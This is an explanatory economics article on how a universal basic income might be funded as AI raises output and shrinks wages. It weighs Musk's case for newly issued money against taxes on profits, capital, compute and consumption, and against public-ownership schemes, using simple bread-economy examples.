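# Paying for a universal basic income out of AI productivity: deflation, money printing and scarcity

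## What a universal basic income is, and how money relates to prices

Artificial intelligence (AI) may greatly increase what an economy produces while reducing the paid work that gives most people their share of it. Some people, including Elon Musk, say a government could then create money and send it to everyone, because the extra goods would hold prices down. Others say payments on that scale must cause inflation, however much AI produces.

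The reason for sending cheques is a forecast about wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider the extreme case of an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They expect growth to speed up and labour's share of income to fall steeply, so that most of the gains may go to a narrow group of owners unless governments step in. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (Reason, 2026) disputes this forecast. It agrees that AI will push prices down, but expects people to keep finding jobs, as they have through some 300 years of mechanisation.

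### The payment

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no means test and no duty to work. It goes to individuals, not households, and they can spend it as they like. The standard definition, given in the Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income*, excludes single grants, food and vouchers. It leaves open both the amount and the source of funding, so people who agree on a UBI can still disagree about who should pay for it. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, prefers public funds that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven wealth.

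Means-tested aid, by contrast, goes only to people whose income or savings fall below some line, and it shrinks as they earn more. If a benefit of 1,000 dollars a month falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earns 600 dollars receives 700, and someone who earns 2,000 receives nothing. Under a UBI of the same size, both would receive the full 1,000. The state would recover money from the better-off by taxing what they earn, so the sum of all the cheques overstates the net cost. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses a separate term, guaranteed income, for regular, unconditional cash payments that go only to chosen residents.

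Musk's phrase "universal high income" means a UBI large enough to live well on. Karl Widerquist, a long-standing advocate of UBI, sees little new in it. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he writes that "basic" can mean a base under whatever else a person earns, however high that base is.

### Loaves and dollars

How well anyone can live on such a payment depends on what the money buys. Economists call the amount of money a person receives nominal income, and the goods it will buy real income. If an economy made only bread, and people spent 100 dollars a year on 100 loaves, each loaf would cost one dollar. The table shows what happens to the price when the dollars double, when the loaves double, and when both do.

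| | Dollars spent (nominal income) | Loaves made (real income) | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Dollars double | 200 | 100 | $2.00 |
| Loaves double | 100 | 200 | $0.50 |
| Both double | 200 | 200 | $1.00 |

Doubling only the dollars gives people twice the money but no more to eat, while doubling only the loaves gives them twice as much to eat with the same money. People who propose paying for a UBI with new money are thinking of the bottom row of the table.

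The table is a simple case of the quantity equation:

MV = PY

Here M is the stock of money and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced in a year. P is the general price level, an average over everything people buy. V is velocity, the value of a year's output divided by the stock of money. Velocity matters because the same dollar can be spent more than once. In an example from a Macmillan textbook chapter, people buy 60 loaves a year at 50 cents each, for total sales of 30 dollars. If only 10 dollars exist, each must change hands three times.

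Humphrey, in *Algebraic Quantity Equations Before Fisher and Pigou*, traces the first rudimentary versions of this idea to John Briscoe in 1694 and Henry Lloyd in 1771, both of whom left out velocity. Lloyd also proved the result in the third row of the table, that multiplying the quantity of goods by some number while keeping money fixed divides prices by that number.

For most purposes the equation is handier as a statement about growth rates:

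inflation = money growth + velocity growth − real output growth

If money grows by 5 per cent a year, velocity is steady and output grows by 3 per cent, prices rise by about 2 per cent. If AI raises output growth to 10 per cent and nothing else changes, prices fall by about 5 per cent. These figures are approximate because subtracting growth rates is accurate only for small changes. If the number of loaves doubles while money and velocity stay the same, the price of bread falls by half, although subtracting the growth rates would give a fall of 100 per cent.

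### What the equation cannot settle

MV = PY is true by definition, because economists define V as PY divided by M. Suppose the state prints 100 new dollars for the bread economy and everyone puts them in a drawer. M has doubled, V has halved, and a loaf still costs a dollar. The equation would also hold if people spent the new dollars and the price doubled. It therefore can't predict how a UBI funded with new money would affect prices.

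Forecasting requires assumptions about behaviour. The best-known set is the quantity theory of money, which assumes that velocity (V) stays constant and that output depends on labour, capital and technology but not on the amount of money. If both assumptions hold, prices must rise in proportion to money. The chapter from Macmillan attributes the constancy of V to people's habits. If people like to hold money worth a fixed fraction k of their real income, then M/P = kY, and V is 1/k. These habits can change. When cash machines arrived, people could carry less cash between visits to the bank, so k fell and V rose.

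The assumption that output stays fixed can also fail. If bakers have too few customers, new money may lead them to bake more bread instead of raising prices, but they can't bake more if every oven is already full. So the claim that printing money must cause inflation depends on assumptions about velocity (V) and output (Y) as well as the money supply (M), and so does the claim that AI will prevent inflation.

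### Where money comes from

M also needs care, because "money" can mean two different stocks. Base money is cash plus the balances that banks hold at the central bank, known as reserves. Broad money is cash plus the public's bank deposits, which is the money households and companies can spend. *Money in the modern economy*, by the Bank of England economists McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), describes all money as IOUs that everyone trusts. A banknote is the central bank's IOU to whoever holds it, and a deposit is a commercial bank's IOU to its customer. Deposits made up 97 per cent of broad money in Britain at the end of 2013.

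Commercial banks create most of those deposits themselves, by lending. The companion article, *Money creation in the modern economy* (2014), uses a mortgage as an example. The bank credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, rather than handing over banknotes or passing on a saver's deposit, so the loan and the deposit are created at the same time. Repaying the loan destroys the money. Banks can't lend without limit, because they must make a profit and satisfy their regulators, and because the central bank influences how much people want to borrow by setting the interest rate on reserves. The central bank can also add money directly by buying assets such as government bonds, which is called quantitative easing. It pays with new reserves, and the seller ends up with a new bank deposit.

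For a UBI, newly issued money means money the state or its central bank creates to make a payment, without taxing or borrowing from the public. Such a payment adds to both stocks. The central bank credits the government's account, the government pays a household, and the household's bank records a new deposit as a liability and new reserves as an asset. Because the deposit didn't come from a loan, no repayment is due that would later cancel it. The household may still use it to pay off an old debt to the bank, in which case the deposit disappears at once without being spent on goods or services.

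### Taxing, borrowing and issuing

A government can pay for a transfer by taxing, borrowing from the public or issuing money. In June 2026, Musk suggested sending people money "directly" from the Treasury but did not specify a funding mechanism, according to The American Bazaar's *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (2026). Any of the three methods could fund such payments.

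The bread economy shows how they differ and how much they have in common. Suppose it has two inhabitants with yearly incomes of 90 dollars and 10 dollars, and both spend all of it. At a dollar a loaf, the first eats 90 loaves a year and the second eats 10. The state then decides to pay both of them the same basic income.

Suppose two people earn 90 dollars and 10 dollars, and spend it all on bread at one dollar a loaf. The government could tax all income at 50 per cent, which raises 50 dollars, and pay 25 dollars to each person. The first person then has 70 dollars and the second has 30. Total spending is still 100 dollars, so the price of bread stays the same, and the first person buys 70 loaves and the second buys 30.

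The state could instead borrow the 50 dollars from the richer of the two. This year the richer one eats 65 loaves and the poorer one eats 35, and the richer one also holds a government bond. The state must later find the money to repay the bond with interest, so borrowing postpones the decision about who pays.

The state could instead print 100 dollars and give 50 to each person. They now have 140 dollars and 60, but because 200 dollars are being spent on the same 100 loaves, the price doubles. They eat 70 loaves and 30, as they did under the tax. The rise in prices has the same effect as the tax because it reduces what the richer person's own 90 dollars can buy. Economists call the real resources a state gains by issuing money seigniorage, and in this case the state has passed all of them on to the two people.

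If machines double the bread supply in the same year, the printing causes no inflation. The price stays at a dollar, and the richer person eats 140 loaves while the poorer one eats 60. If the state had printed nothing, the price would have halved and they would have eaten 180 and 20. The printing still moves 40 loaves to the poorer person, because it cancels a fall in prices that would have benefited mainly the richer one.

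In Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?*, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, describes how money creation could pay for government spending in practice. In his example, Congress approves a one-off programme of 100 billion dollars, and the Federal Reserve credits that sum to the Treasury's account. It could equally buy 100 billion dollars of new government bonds, hold them indefinitely and return the interest to the Treasury. Ordinary borrowing means higher taxes later, and households that expect those taxes may save part of what they receive. Money creation does not add to future taxes, so Bernanke expects it to raise spending by more.

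That advantage depends on the public believing that the new money is permanent. Agur, Capelle and colleagues (2022), in the International Monetary Fund paper *Monetary Finance*, treat permanence as the main difference from quantitative easing, which central banks expect to unwind. The advantage also depends on interest, which central banks now commonly pay on the reserves that banks hold with them. If they pay about the same rate on the new reserves as the government pays on its bonds, issuing money saves the state almost nothing compared with borrowing.

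### One price and all prices

Deflation is a fall in the general price level. (In disinflation, prices still rise, but more slowly than before.) In *Deflation*, Bernanke (2002) stresses the word "general". The price of one kind of good may fall because its makers have become more productive or because buyers have lost interest, but deflation occurs only when price falls are so widespread that a broad index, such as the consumer price index, keeps going down. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, which an economy with a single good hides because it has only one price.

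When one good gets cheaper, its relative price falls, meaning its price measured against other goods. Suppose the bread economy also has housing, and people spend 50 dollars on 50 loaves at a dollar each and 50 dollars on renting five rooms at ten dollars each. Machines then double the supply of bread, while the number of rooms stays at five. If people still spend half their money on each, bread falls to 50 cents and a room still costs ten dollars. A basket of 50 loaves and five rooms now costs 75 dollars instead of 100, so the general price level has fallen by a quarter.

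Suppose the state now issues just enough money to undo that fall, which here means raising total spending by a third. A loaf then costs 67 cents and a room 13.33 dollars. The old basket costs 100 dollars again, so a statistician would report no inflation, but rents have gone up by a third. A room that used to cost as much as ten loaves now costs as much as twenty, with or without the new money.

In terms of the equation, the dispute over deflation is about whether AI will make Y grow faster than MV, so that P falls unless somebody acts. The answer depends on how fast output grows and on what central banks and borrowers do to M in the meantime. The dispute over money printing is about how far a government can raise M, month after month, before P rises too. That depends partly on V, since people may spend the new money or hold on to it, and partly on how much more banks lend.

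The equation leaves out the scarcity of particular goods. Y is total output and P is an average of prices, so neither shows whether the extra output is bread or housing, or who gets it. Pratyush Rai, the head of an AI company, objected to Musk's plan on this ground in a post that appears in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. He wrote that if everyone gets a large cheque, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". That could be true even if P did not change.

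## The case for paying it with newly issued money

Elon Musk is the best-known supporter of paying people with new money. On 17 April 2026 he posted on X that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, Fox Business reported. The cheques would not cause inflation, he wrote, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

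Musk went further in a second post that month, which the American attorney Ellen Brown quotes in her 2026 series *The Abundance Paradigm*. He granted that in a normal economy new money only raises the price of what already exists, so people "do NOT get more stuff". But if machines massively increase output, he wrote, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation".

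In terms of the quantity equation, Musk expects real output (Y) to grow much faster than money (M), which lowers prices (P) if velocity (V) is steady. If the cheques add no more to M than the gap between the two growth rates, they only offset that fall, as in the last row of the bread table. The reasoning is sound given these assumptions. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, disputed the forecast, writing on X that AI and robots will not make output grow enough faster than money or demand to prevent inflation.

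Musk's argument for printing money depends on deflation, a fall in prices. "Disinflation" is the wrong word for what he fears, because it means a slower rise in prices, which a central bank wants when inflation is too high and which is no reason to print money. By June he was using the word "deflation". In a post covered by the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, he wrote that the Treasury should send people money because "we will desperately be fighting deflation". He has also said on a podcast that deflation could arrive within three years.

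Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, but he has not explained why. A central bank can credit accounts with any sum, so the obstacle would have to be legal or political. Any such obstacle would also limit the cheques, which could then soften the deflation but not prevent it.

### Tenfold growth and the end of money

In March 2026 Musk told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that the economy would be about ten times its current size in ten years, barring something like a third world war. That is growth of about 26 per cent a year, and total spending would have to grow as fast to keep prices level. When users of X asked him in April how everyone could afford a penthouse, he said everyone could have one because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal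 High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*.

By June, Musk was predicting that money would lose its purpose. *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports another conversation with Diamandis, in which Musk said robots would make so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans".

Musk gave his fullest account in July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether a universal income would have to be funded by much higher taxes on capital. Musk replied that the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks". When she objected that this would cause inflation, he said inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". He argued that if output rises by a thousand per cent, the state can create money "in the database" and prices will still fall, provided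 money grows more slowly than output. But the ratio of money to goods is closer to the price level than to inflation. It also leaves out velocity, the rate at which money is spent, so prices could rise even if money grew more slowly than output.

In the same interview, Musk predicted that "money won't matter in 2036" and that taxes would become somewhat irrelevant too, though he expects to pay "many trillions" in tax himself. The cheques would then stop mattering as well, but he accepted that people would need money "between now and then", which makes the cheques a measure for the transition. He expects that period to be "a bumpy road", and it is when his argument is weakest, because machines may take many jobs before they produce the abundance of goods that is supposed to hold prices down.

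The investor Vinod Khosla raised a different doubt. He wrote that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traces this reply to Khosla's view that producing plenty and distributing it are separate problems. A reporter made a similar point at the White House on 29 September, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. Musk had said that an age of abundance with a universal high income was the most likely outcome, and that robots would give everyone better medical care than he gets now. "Not if they haven't got a job," the reporter called out, and Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

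Musk's July 2026 proposal came with no amount, eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or draft law (Barrington, 2026, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*). Without an amount, nobody can check whether the new money would stay below the growth in output, which is the one condition in Musk's argument. An earlier plan linked to Musk was more specific. In February 2025 President Trump suggested payments out of the savings from DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that Musk led, and one version would have paid up to 5,000 dollars per tax-paying household if the savings reached 2 trillion dollars. It never became law, and it would have returned money the government had not spent, whereas the 2026 proposal relies on creating new money.

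### Interest, and customers for the machines

Brown, who founded the Public Banking Institute, starts from the fact that banks create most money by lending. A loan creates the principal but not the interest, so she argues that borrowers as a group can pay the interest only by borrowing more or drawing on existing funds, and that debt therefore compounds until somebody goes bankrupt. She puts the world's debts at 353 trillion dollars, or 305 per cent of annual output, and concludes that nobody can ever repay them.

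This part of her case is weak. Suppose a baker borrows 100 dollars, the only money in existence, and owes 110. The baker first pays the 10 dollars of interest, which the bank spends on wages and dividends. The people who receive them buy bread, so the baker has 100 dollars again and can repay the loan. The same dollars can pay interest many times over, and trouble comes only if the bank or its owners don't spend them. A debt of three years' output also doesn't prove that the system must fail, any more than a mortgage of three years' salary proves that a household is bankrupt.

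She wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, free of interest, as Lincoln's government did with its greenbacks. She rejects going through the Federal Reserve because it buys interest-bearing bonds and, since 2008, has paid interest on the reserves that banks hold with it. Her plan would avoid the interest on bonds, but the Federal Reserve would still pay interest on the reserves that Treasury cheques add.

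She also argues that an automated economy could run short of customers. Machines "don't need food, clothing, shelter", so if they replace workers, somebody else must buy what they make. She expects too little money chasing too many goods, the reverse of the old worry about printing money. Prices would fall because firms couldn't find buyers. The firms would then lay people off, which would remove more buyers, and the economy would shrink even though it could produce plenty. She recalls the 1930s, when food rotted in the fields while people who had lost their jobs went hungry. In her view, sending new money to the whole population, in step with output, would prevent this.

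In the second part of the series, Brown considers a proposal by the Chinese entrepreneur Simon Lin to tax the companies that profit from automation. She objects that the tax would finance the government but leave consumers without purchasing power. But if the government paid out the proceeds as a UBI, consumers would have that purchasing power without any new money. To show that the state must print money, she needs to show that total spending would otherwise be too low, which she can't infer from a fall in wages alone.

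### Douglas and the A + B theorem

A British engineer, Clifford Hugh Douglas, tried to prove this about a century ago. While working at an aircraft factory during the First World War, he noticed that its weekly costs exceeded what it paid in wages and salaries. He built his theory of Social Credit on this observation, in books such as *Credit-Power and Democracy* (1920) and *Social Credit* (1924).

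Douglas divided a firm's payments into two groups. Group A is what the firm pays individuals in wages, salaries and dividends. Group B is what it pays other organisations for raw materials, bank charges and the like. The firm's prices must cover A + B, but the public receives only A as income. He concluded that the public can never afford everything industry makes unless somebody lends it the difference. He wanted the state to close the gap with new credit, partly through a discount on retail prices and partly through a "national dividend" for every citizen. He thought people were entitled to the dividend because modern production depends on inventions that everybody has inherited, an argument that also suits an economy of robots.

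Economists replied that one firm's B payments become income for somebody at another firm. In the example below, a farm sells wheat to a mill, which sells flour to a bakery, which sells bread to the public.

| Firm | Paid to individuals (A) | Paid to other firms (B) | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Mill | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Bakery | $40 | $60 | $100 |

The three firms together pay individuals 100 dollars, which equals the price of the bread. The apparent gap of 60 comes from counting only the bakery, which pays individuals 40 dollars. Douglas's followers answered that the farm paid its workers months ago and the workers have already spent the money. In a steady economy this doesn't matter, because the farm is meanwhile paying its workers to grow the next crop.

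Incomes can still fall short of prices when firms save money to replace equipment. Suppose the bakery also charges ten dollars a year for wear on its oven, so that the bread costs 110 dollars. The people who built the oven earned and spent their wages years ago. If the bakery puts the ten dollars aside and nobody buys an oven this year, incomes fall ten dollars short of prices. If another bakery buys an oven this year, its builders earn the missing ten dollars. In his *General Theory* (1936), John Maynard Keynes wrote that Douglas would have been nearer the truth if he had counted only the money that firms set aside for renewals and do not currently spend. Whether there is a shortfall therefore depends on whether the money that some people and firms save comes back as somebody else's spending.

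### If wages really do shrink

The same test applies to automation. Suppose machines take over the farm, the mill and the bakery, and wages fall to zero. All 100 dollars now go to the owners as profit, which they can spend on bread. Incomes still equal the price of the bread, so there is no automatic gap of the kind Brown describes.

What happens next depends on how much the owners spend. If they spend the full 100 dollars, on bread or on building more machines, total spending is as high as before, but the former workers still starve. The state can't print an income for them without raising prices unless output grows too. If the owners spend 70 dollars and leave 30 idle, some bread goes unsold or its price falls. The state could then create 30 dollars and give them to the former workers, and spending would return to 100 dollars with no rise in prices.

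The case for new money depends on how much the owners save beyond what anyone invests. Falling wages make a shortfall in spending more likely, because rich households usually save a larger part of their income than workers do. Heavy investment in data centres and robots makes it less likely. A central bank would respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow. The shortfall would persist only if those cuts were too weak to close it.

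### Payments adjusted to spare capacity

Some current advocates of basic income base their proposals on this shortfall. Geoff Crocker, a British writer, argues in *Basic Income and Sovereign Money* (2020) that automation has let output grow faster than wages, and that households have borrowed to fill the gap. He proposes that the state pay a basic income with money it creates without borrowing, up to the limit of what the economy can produce.

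The American advocate Alex Howlett proposes finding that limit through what he calls a "calibrated basic income". The state would start with a small payment and raise it in steps as long as firms respond by producing more. When the payment begins to cause inflation, the state would hold it there. Howlett adds that central banks already prop up spending by keeping credit cheap. They could raise interest rates as the payment grew, so that people borrowed less and state money partly replaced money created by banks.

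This is the most defensible version of the view because it doesn't require anyone to predict when abundance will come. The payment will climb if Musk is right and stay small if Sanyal is right. However, it may well stay too small to live on. The method also relies on inflation as a signal, and inflation can take a year or more to respond to extra spending and has many other causes.

### What has to go right

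All these proposals need the extra output to arrive before the money or with it. Brown partly concedes this. She favours a publicly owned investment fund alongside the cheques, and praises it because it would avoid large payments "before the supply side has fully expanded". She also says that machines do not yet do most of the work in the economy, and she treats energy as the biggest physical hurdle in the United States. Her answers include space-based solar power, small nuclear reactors and fusion, much of which engineers have yet to build at scale. The extra output must also consist of things people want to buy. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's logic for goods whose makers can expand supply, but not for land, whose quantity is fixed.

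The proposals also work only if spending would be too low without the cheques. If owners, firms and the central bank already keep the economy at capacity, people spending the new money can only compete with existing buyers for the same goods.

Finally, the state must be able to stop issuing the money, which is awkward because a UBI is meant to be regular. If prices start to climb and the state cuts the cheques, people without wages lose income just as their food gets more expensive. The state could keep paying and tax some of the money back, but then taxpayers would be funding part of the UBI. The danger also grows as unspent money accumulates. In the bread economy, owners who leave 30 dollars idle every year will hold 300 after ten years, three times what the whole economy spends on bread in a year. If they then decided to spend it, halting the cheques would not remove the money already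 in their accounts.

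## The case for paying it from taxes or public ownership

Unless the economy has idle workers and machines that could make more goods, a UBI lets its recipients buy goods that other people would otherwise have bought. In the bread economy, printing money took loaves from the richer inhabitant just as the tax did, even in the year when machines doubled the supply. Supporters of taxation conclude that a legislature should choose who gives up goods they could otherwise have bought, since somebody has to.

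When a government prints money to fund a UBI, nobody decides who pays for it. The cost falls most heavily on people whose savings or incomes are fixed in dollars, such as bank depositors and pensioners on fixed annuities. The owner of a robot factory loses much less, because the factory's products sell for more when prices rise. An owner who borrowed to build the factory may even gain, because inflation shrinks the real value of the debt. So the people who profit most from AI might contribute least to the UBI.

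In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (April 2026), Karl Widerquist argues against relying on new money to fund the payment. He accepts that output might outgrow the money supply, as Musk predicts, but calls it "wishful thinking" to count on this every year. He expects that the people who gain from the payment will at some point spend enough to push prices up, and that the government will then have to hold back spending by the wealthy. He thinks a well-targeted tax is the best tool for that. His position leaves room for new money in years when the economy has spare capacity. The tax is useful here mainly because it frees goods for other people to buy, since the state could create the dollars anyway.

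A tax can also redistribute existing output this year, whereas Musk's cheques depend on goods that machines have yet to make. Widerquist wants a UBI now because he thinks low wages and insecure work have been getting worse for decades, even without a lasting rise in unemployment.

But a tax frees goods only if it makes somebody buy less. If the owners of the bread machines again spend only 70 of their 100 dollars, the state can tax the other 30 and give it to the former workers. This restores spending as printing money would, but the owners don't build up savings to spend later.

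If the owners already spend all 100, the effect on the price of bread depends on what they cut to pay the tax. If they eat less bread, the former workers eat it instead and the price stays the same. If they order fewer machines instead, more people compete for the same loaves, so bread becomes more expensive now and there are fewer machines to bake it in later years. The choice of tax therefore affects prices as well as fairness.

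### Profits and capital gains

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains (profit from a rise in an asset's value) only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. He expects fast growth to supply the tax base, but he gives no rates and does not say which companies are relevant.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which his company, Anthropic, published alongside the essay, ties the response to the unemployment rate. If unemployment is about 5 per cent, Anthropic proposes training grants, wage insurance and wider access to existing capital accounts, which can't yet hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance. It considers a basic income, public investment funds and other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and says it is less certain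 what to do then.

Shareholders would bear much of a profits tax, although companies may pass part of it on to customers or workers. Its main weakness is that profits can be hard to find. A company that deducts the cost of its data centres as it builds them may report little profit for years, possibly the same years in which people lose their jobs. The gains may also go to a bank or law firm that uses AI to replace staff, which makes "relevant companies" hard to define. If competition forces all these firms to cut their prices, customers receive the gain and there is no extra profit to tax.

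A capital gains tax can raise money from owners whose shares have risen sharply in value, even if the company has never made a profit. But most governments collect it only when the owner sells. A billionaire can instead borrow against the shares and keep them until death, and in the United States the heirs then owe no income tax on the growth in value before they inherited the shares.

### All capital income

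According to a survey by Growiec and colleagues, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel favour a broader tax on all income from capital. It would cover income from the robots, chips, buildings and power stations that AI needs, whoever owns them, so officials wouldn't have to decide which firms count as AI companies.

Such a tax would fall mainly on the rich, who own most of the capital. Economists often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If the state taxes capital and pays everyone the same sum, most people will receive far more than they pay.

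The main weakness of taxing capital is that it can move abroad more easily than workers can. Growiec and colleagues warn that unless governments cooperate, multinational technology companies will shift income to tax havens. The tax also reduces the reward for building the machines the economy depends on. In the survey's model, once AI can do all essential tasks, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck on growth and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent, which makes it the obvious thing to tax. But the survey deliberately leaves people's saving behaviour unspecified, so although the tax narrows inequality in the model, the model can't be used to estimate how much investment the tax would deter.

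### Robots, chips and tokens

Other proposals would tax the equipment or software directly. A robot tax would apply to automated machines, a compute tax to the chips that run AI, and a token tax to the use of AI models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. In each case, the business that buys the machine or service pays first, and its owners and customers share the cost.

Robots are hard to define for tax purposes, since a dishwasher also replaces labour. A tax on electricity avoids this problem because meters already measure how much a factory or data centre uses. However, households and firms that use no AI would also pay the tax unless the law exempted them.

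A token tax can reduce inequality quickly, because fewer people own AI software than own capital in general. However, a tax set as a percentage of the price raises little money while AI companies keep their prices low to win customers. A company can also understate the price when it uses its own model. Growiec and colleagues also expect the revenue to dwindle in the long run, as AI software becomes plentiful and its share of income shrinks.

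The economist Anton Korinek gives two main reasons for taxing AI: to raise revenue and to discourage harm. These aims can conflict. A robot tax that slows automation leaves fewer robots to tax, but a tax meant to fund a UBI works best when people keep building and using them.

Thomas Larsen and colleagues propose collecting the money before anyone builds the machines. Under their plan, as Growiec and colleagues describe it, countries would agree to cap the production of robots and AI chips and to confine AI-run industry to special zones. Companies would bid for permits to build, and the state would pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Evasion would be harder because the state could check for a permit before construction begins. But the plan needs international agreement and close monitoring, and the cap limits output. Part of the permits' value also comes from keeping machines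 scarce, so the dividend would depend partly on scarcity rather than abundance.

### What people spend

Consumption taxes fit Widerquist's aim most directly, because people pay them when they buy things. They also don't reduce the return on saving. Suppose someone has 100 dollars and can earn 10 per cent by saving it for a year. If the state takes a fifth of what people spend, this person can buy 80 dollars' worth of goods now or 88 dollars' worth next year, so waiting still adds 10 per cent. If the state instead takes half of the income from capital, the person can spend 100 dollars now or 105 next year, so waiting adds only 5 per cent.

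A consumption tax and the UBI it pays for can together help the poor, even though the tax alone hits them harder. The usual objection to such a tax is that the poor pay a larger share of their income because they spend a larger share of it. Suppose that one person in the bread economy earns 90 dollars and spends 60, while the other earns 10 and spends it all. A 20 per cent tax on spending takes 12 dollars from the first, or 13 per cent of income, and two dollars from the second, or 20 per cent. If the state divides the 14 dollars equally, each receives seven, which leaves the poorer person five dollars ahead and the richer one five dollars behind.

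According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) think consumption taxes could be the main source of revenue while labour's share of income is falling, but expect these taxes to fail once AI systems use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. For example, if companies spent nearly all their earnings on more data centres, a consumption tax wouldn't reach that money, and the state would have to tax capital directly.

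### Owning a share from the start

Sam Altman's best-known proposal combined taxation with ownership. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5 per cent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of private land, in cash. The fund would pay every adult citizen annually in dollars and shares.

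Altman has since moved further from cash. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him saying that he used to be excited about UBI but now wants people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". According to Knight, Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and suggested public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing capacity. His company, OpenAI, has also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Futurism criticised OpenAI for proposing this instead of an expansion of programmes such as unemployment insurance.

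Public ownership can take two forms. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and may pay the returns to citizens. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the assets themselves and live off the dividends.

In theory, owning 40 per cent of a company's shares and taxing 40 per cent of its profits bring in the same money. If the company makes a profit of 100 dollars from its bread machines and pays it all out, the public gets 40 either way. The two differ in how the public acquires its claim and how easily somebody can take it away.

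If the state buys the shares at the market price, it has to tax or borrow to pay for them, and the sellers receive full value. If investors already expect AI to be hugely profitable, the price reflects those profits, and the fund earns only a normal return. The fund does much better if AI turns out more profitable than investors expected. Korinek and Lockwood therefore treat widely shared stakes in AI companies as a kind of insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. This is a reason to buy early, before share prices reflect a boom.

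The state could instead take shares without paying for them, as Altman's fund would. This taxes existing shareholders, with the company paying the tax in shares. Mark Garman (2025), whose proposal appears in the survey by Growiec and colleagues, would have large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund. To stop firms from avoiding these contributions by moving abroad, he would base them on sales in the country. Once the public holds the shares, it receives dividends wherever the company moves, and the state has less need for high taxes on capital.

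*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models how ownership affects consumption under automation. Households earn the ordinary return on capital plus their share of the profits from automation, and the rest of those profits leaves the household sector. Compared with no automation, automation lowers total consumption when ownership is concentrated and raises it when ownership is broader. However, the broader-ownership scenario also assumes faster productivity growth, less obsolete equipment and less harm to low-skilled workers, so the difference can't be attributed to ownership alone.

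### Why the shares can't be for sale

Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Someone who has lost their job and needs rent money may sell a lifetime of dividends cheaply to someone who can afford to wait. After enough sales, the rich own most of the shares again. Something like this happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many quickly sold them for cash.

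The ban would prevent people from using the shares to buy a home or pay for an emergency. Lenders could get around it by offering cash now in return for future dividends, so the law would also have to restrict borrowing against the shares.

A different problem with a cash UBI is that it can shrink relative to other incomes. Suppose the state pays 12,000 dollars a year when the average income is 60,000, so the payment is a fifth of the average. If average income then grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years while the payment stays fixed, the payment will fall to less than 8 per cent of the average. With the tenfold growth that Musk predicts, it would fall to 2 per cent. If prices are steady, recipients can still buy the same goods, but they have no share in the growth and will be outbid for anything scarce.

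The government has to index a UBI, which means adjusting the payment automatically in line with some measure. Linking it to consumer prices would preserve what it buys but would not give recipients a share of economic growth. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking it to total output or capital, and they favour capital income if a capital tax funds the UBI. The payment would then rise with tax revenue, but it would also fall with it in a slump. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a slower-growing payment. Universal basic capital needs no such formula, because dividends grow with the profits they come from.

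### Who controls the machines

Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the choice between these schemes is mainly about control. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots that could do people's jobs. Under a UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote, and universal basic capital can give that vote to citizens.

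Control matters if people fear that the payments will stop. People whose labour nobody needs can't threaten to strike, as workers can today. Trammell and Ho consider an extreme remedy, in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off. But they point out that rich countries already support many people who don't work, above all the elderly, and that this support could continue indefinitely.

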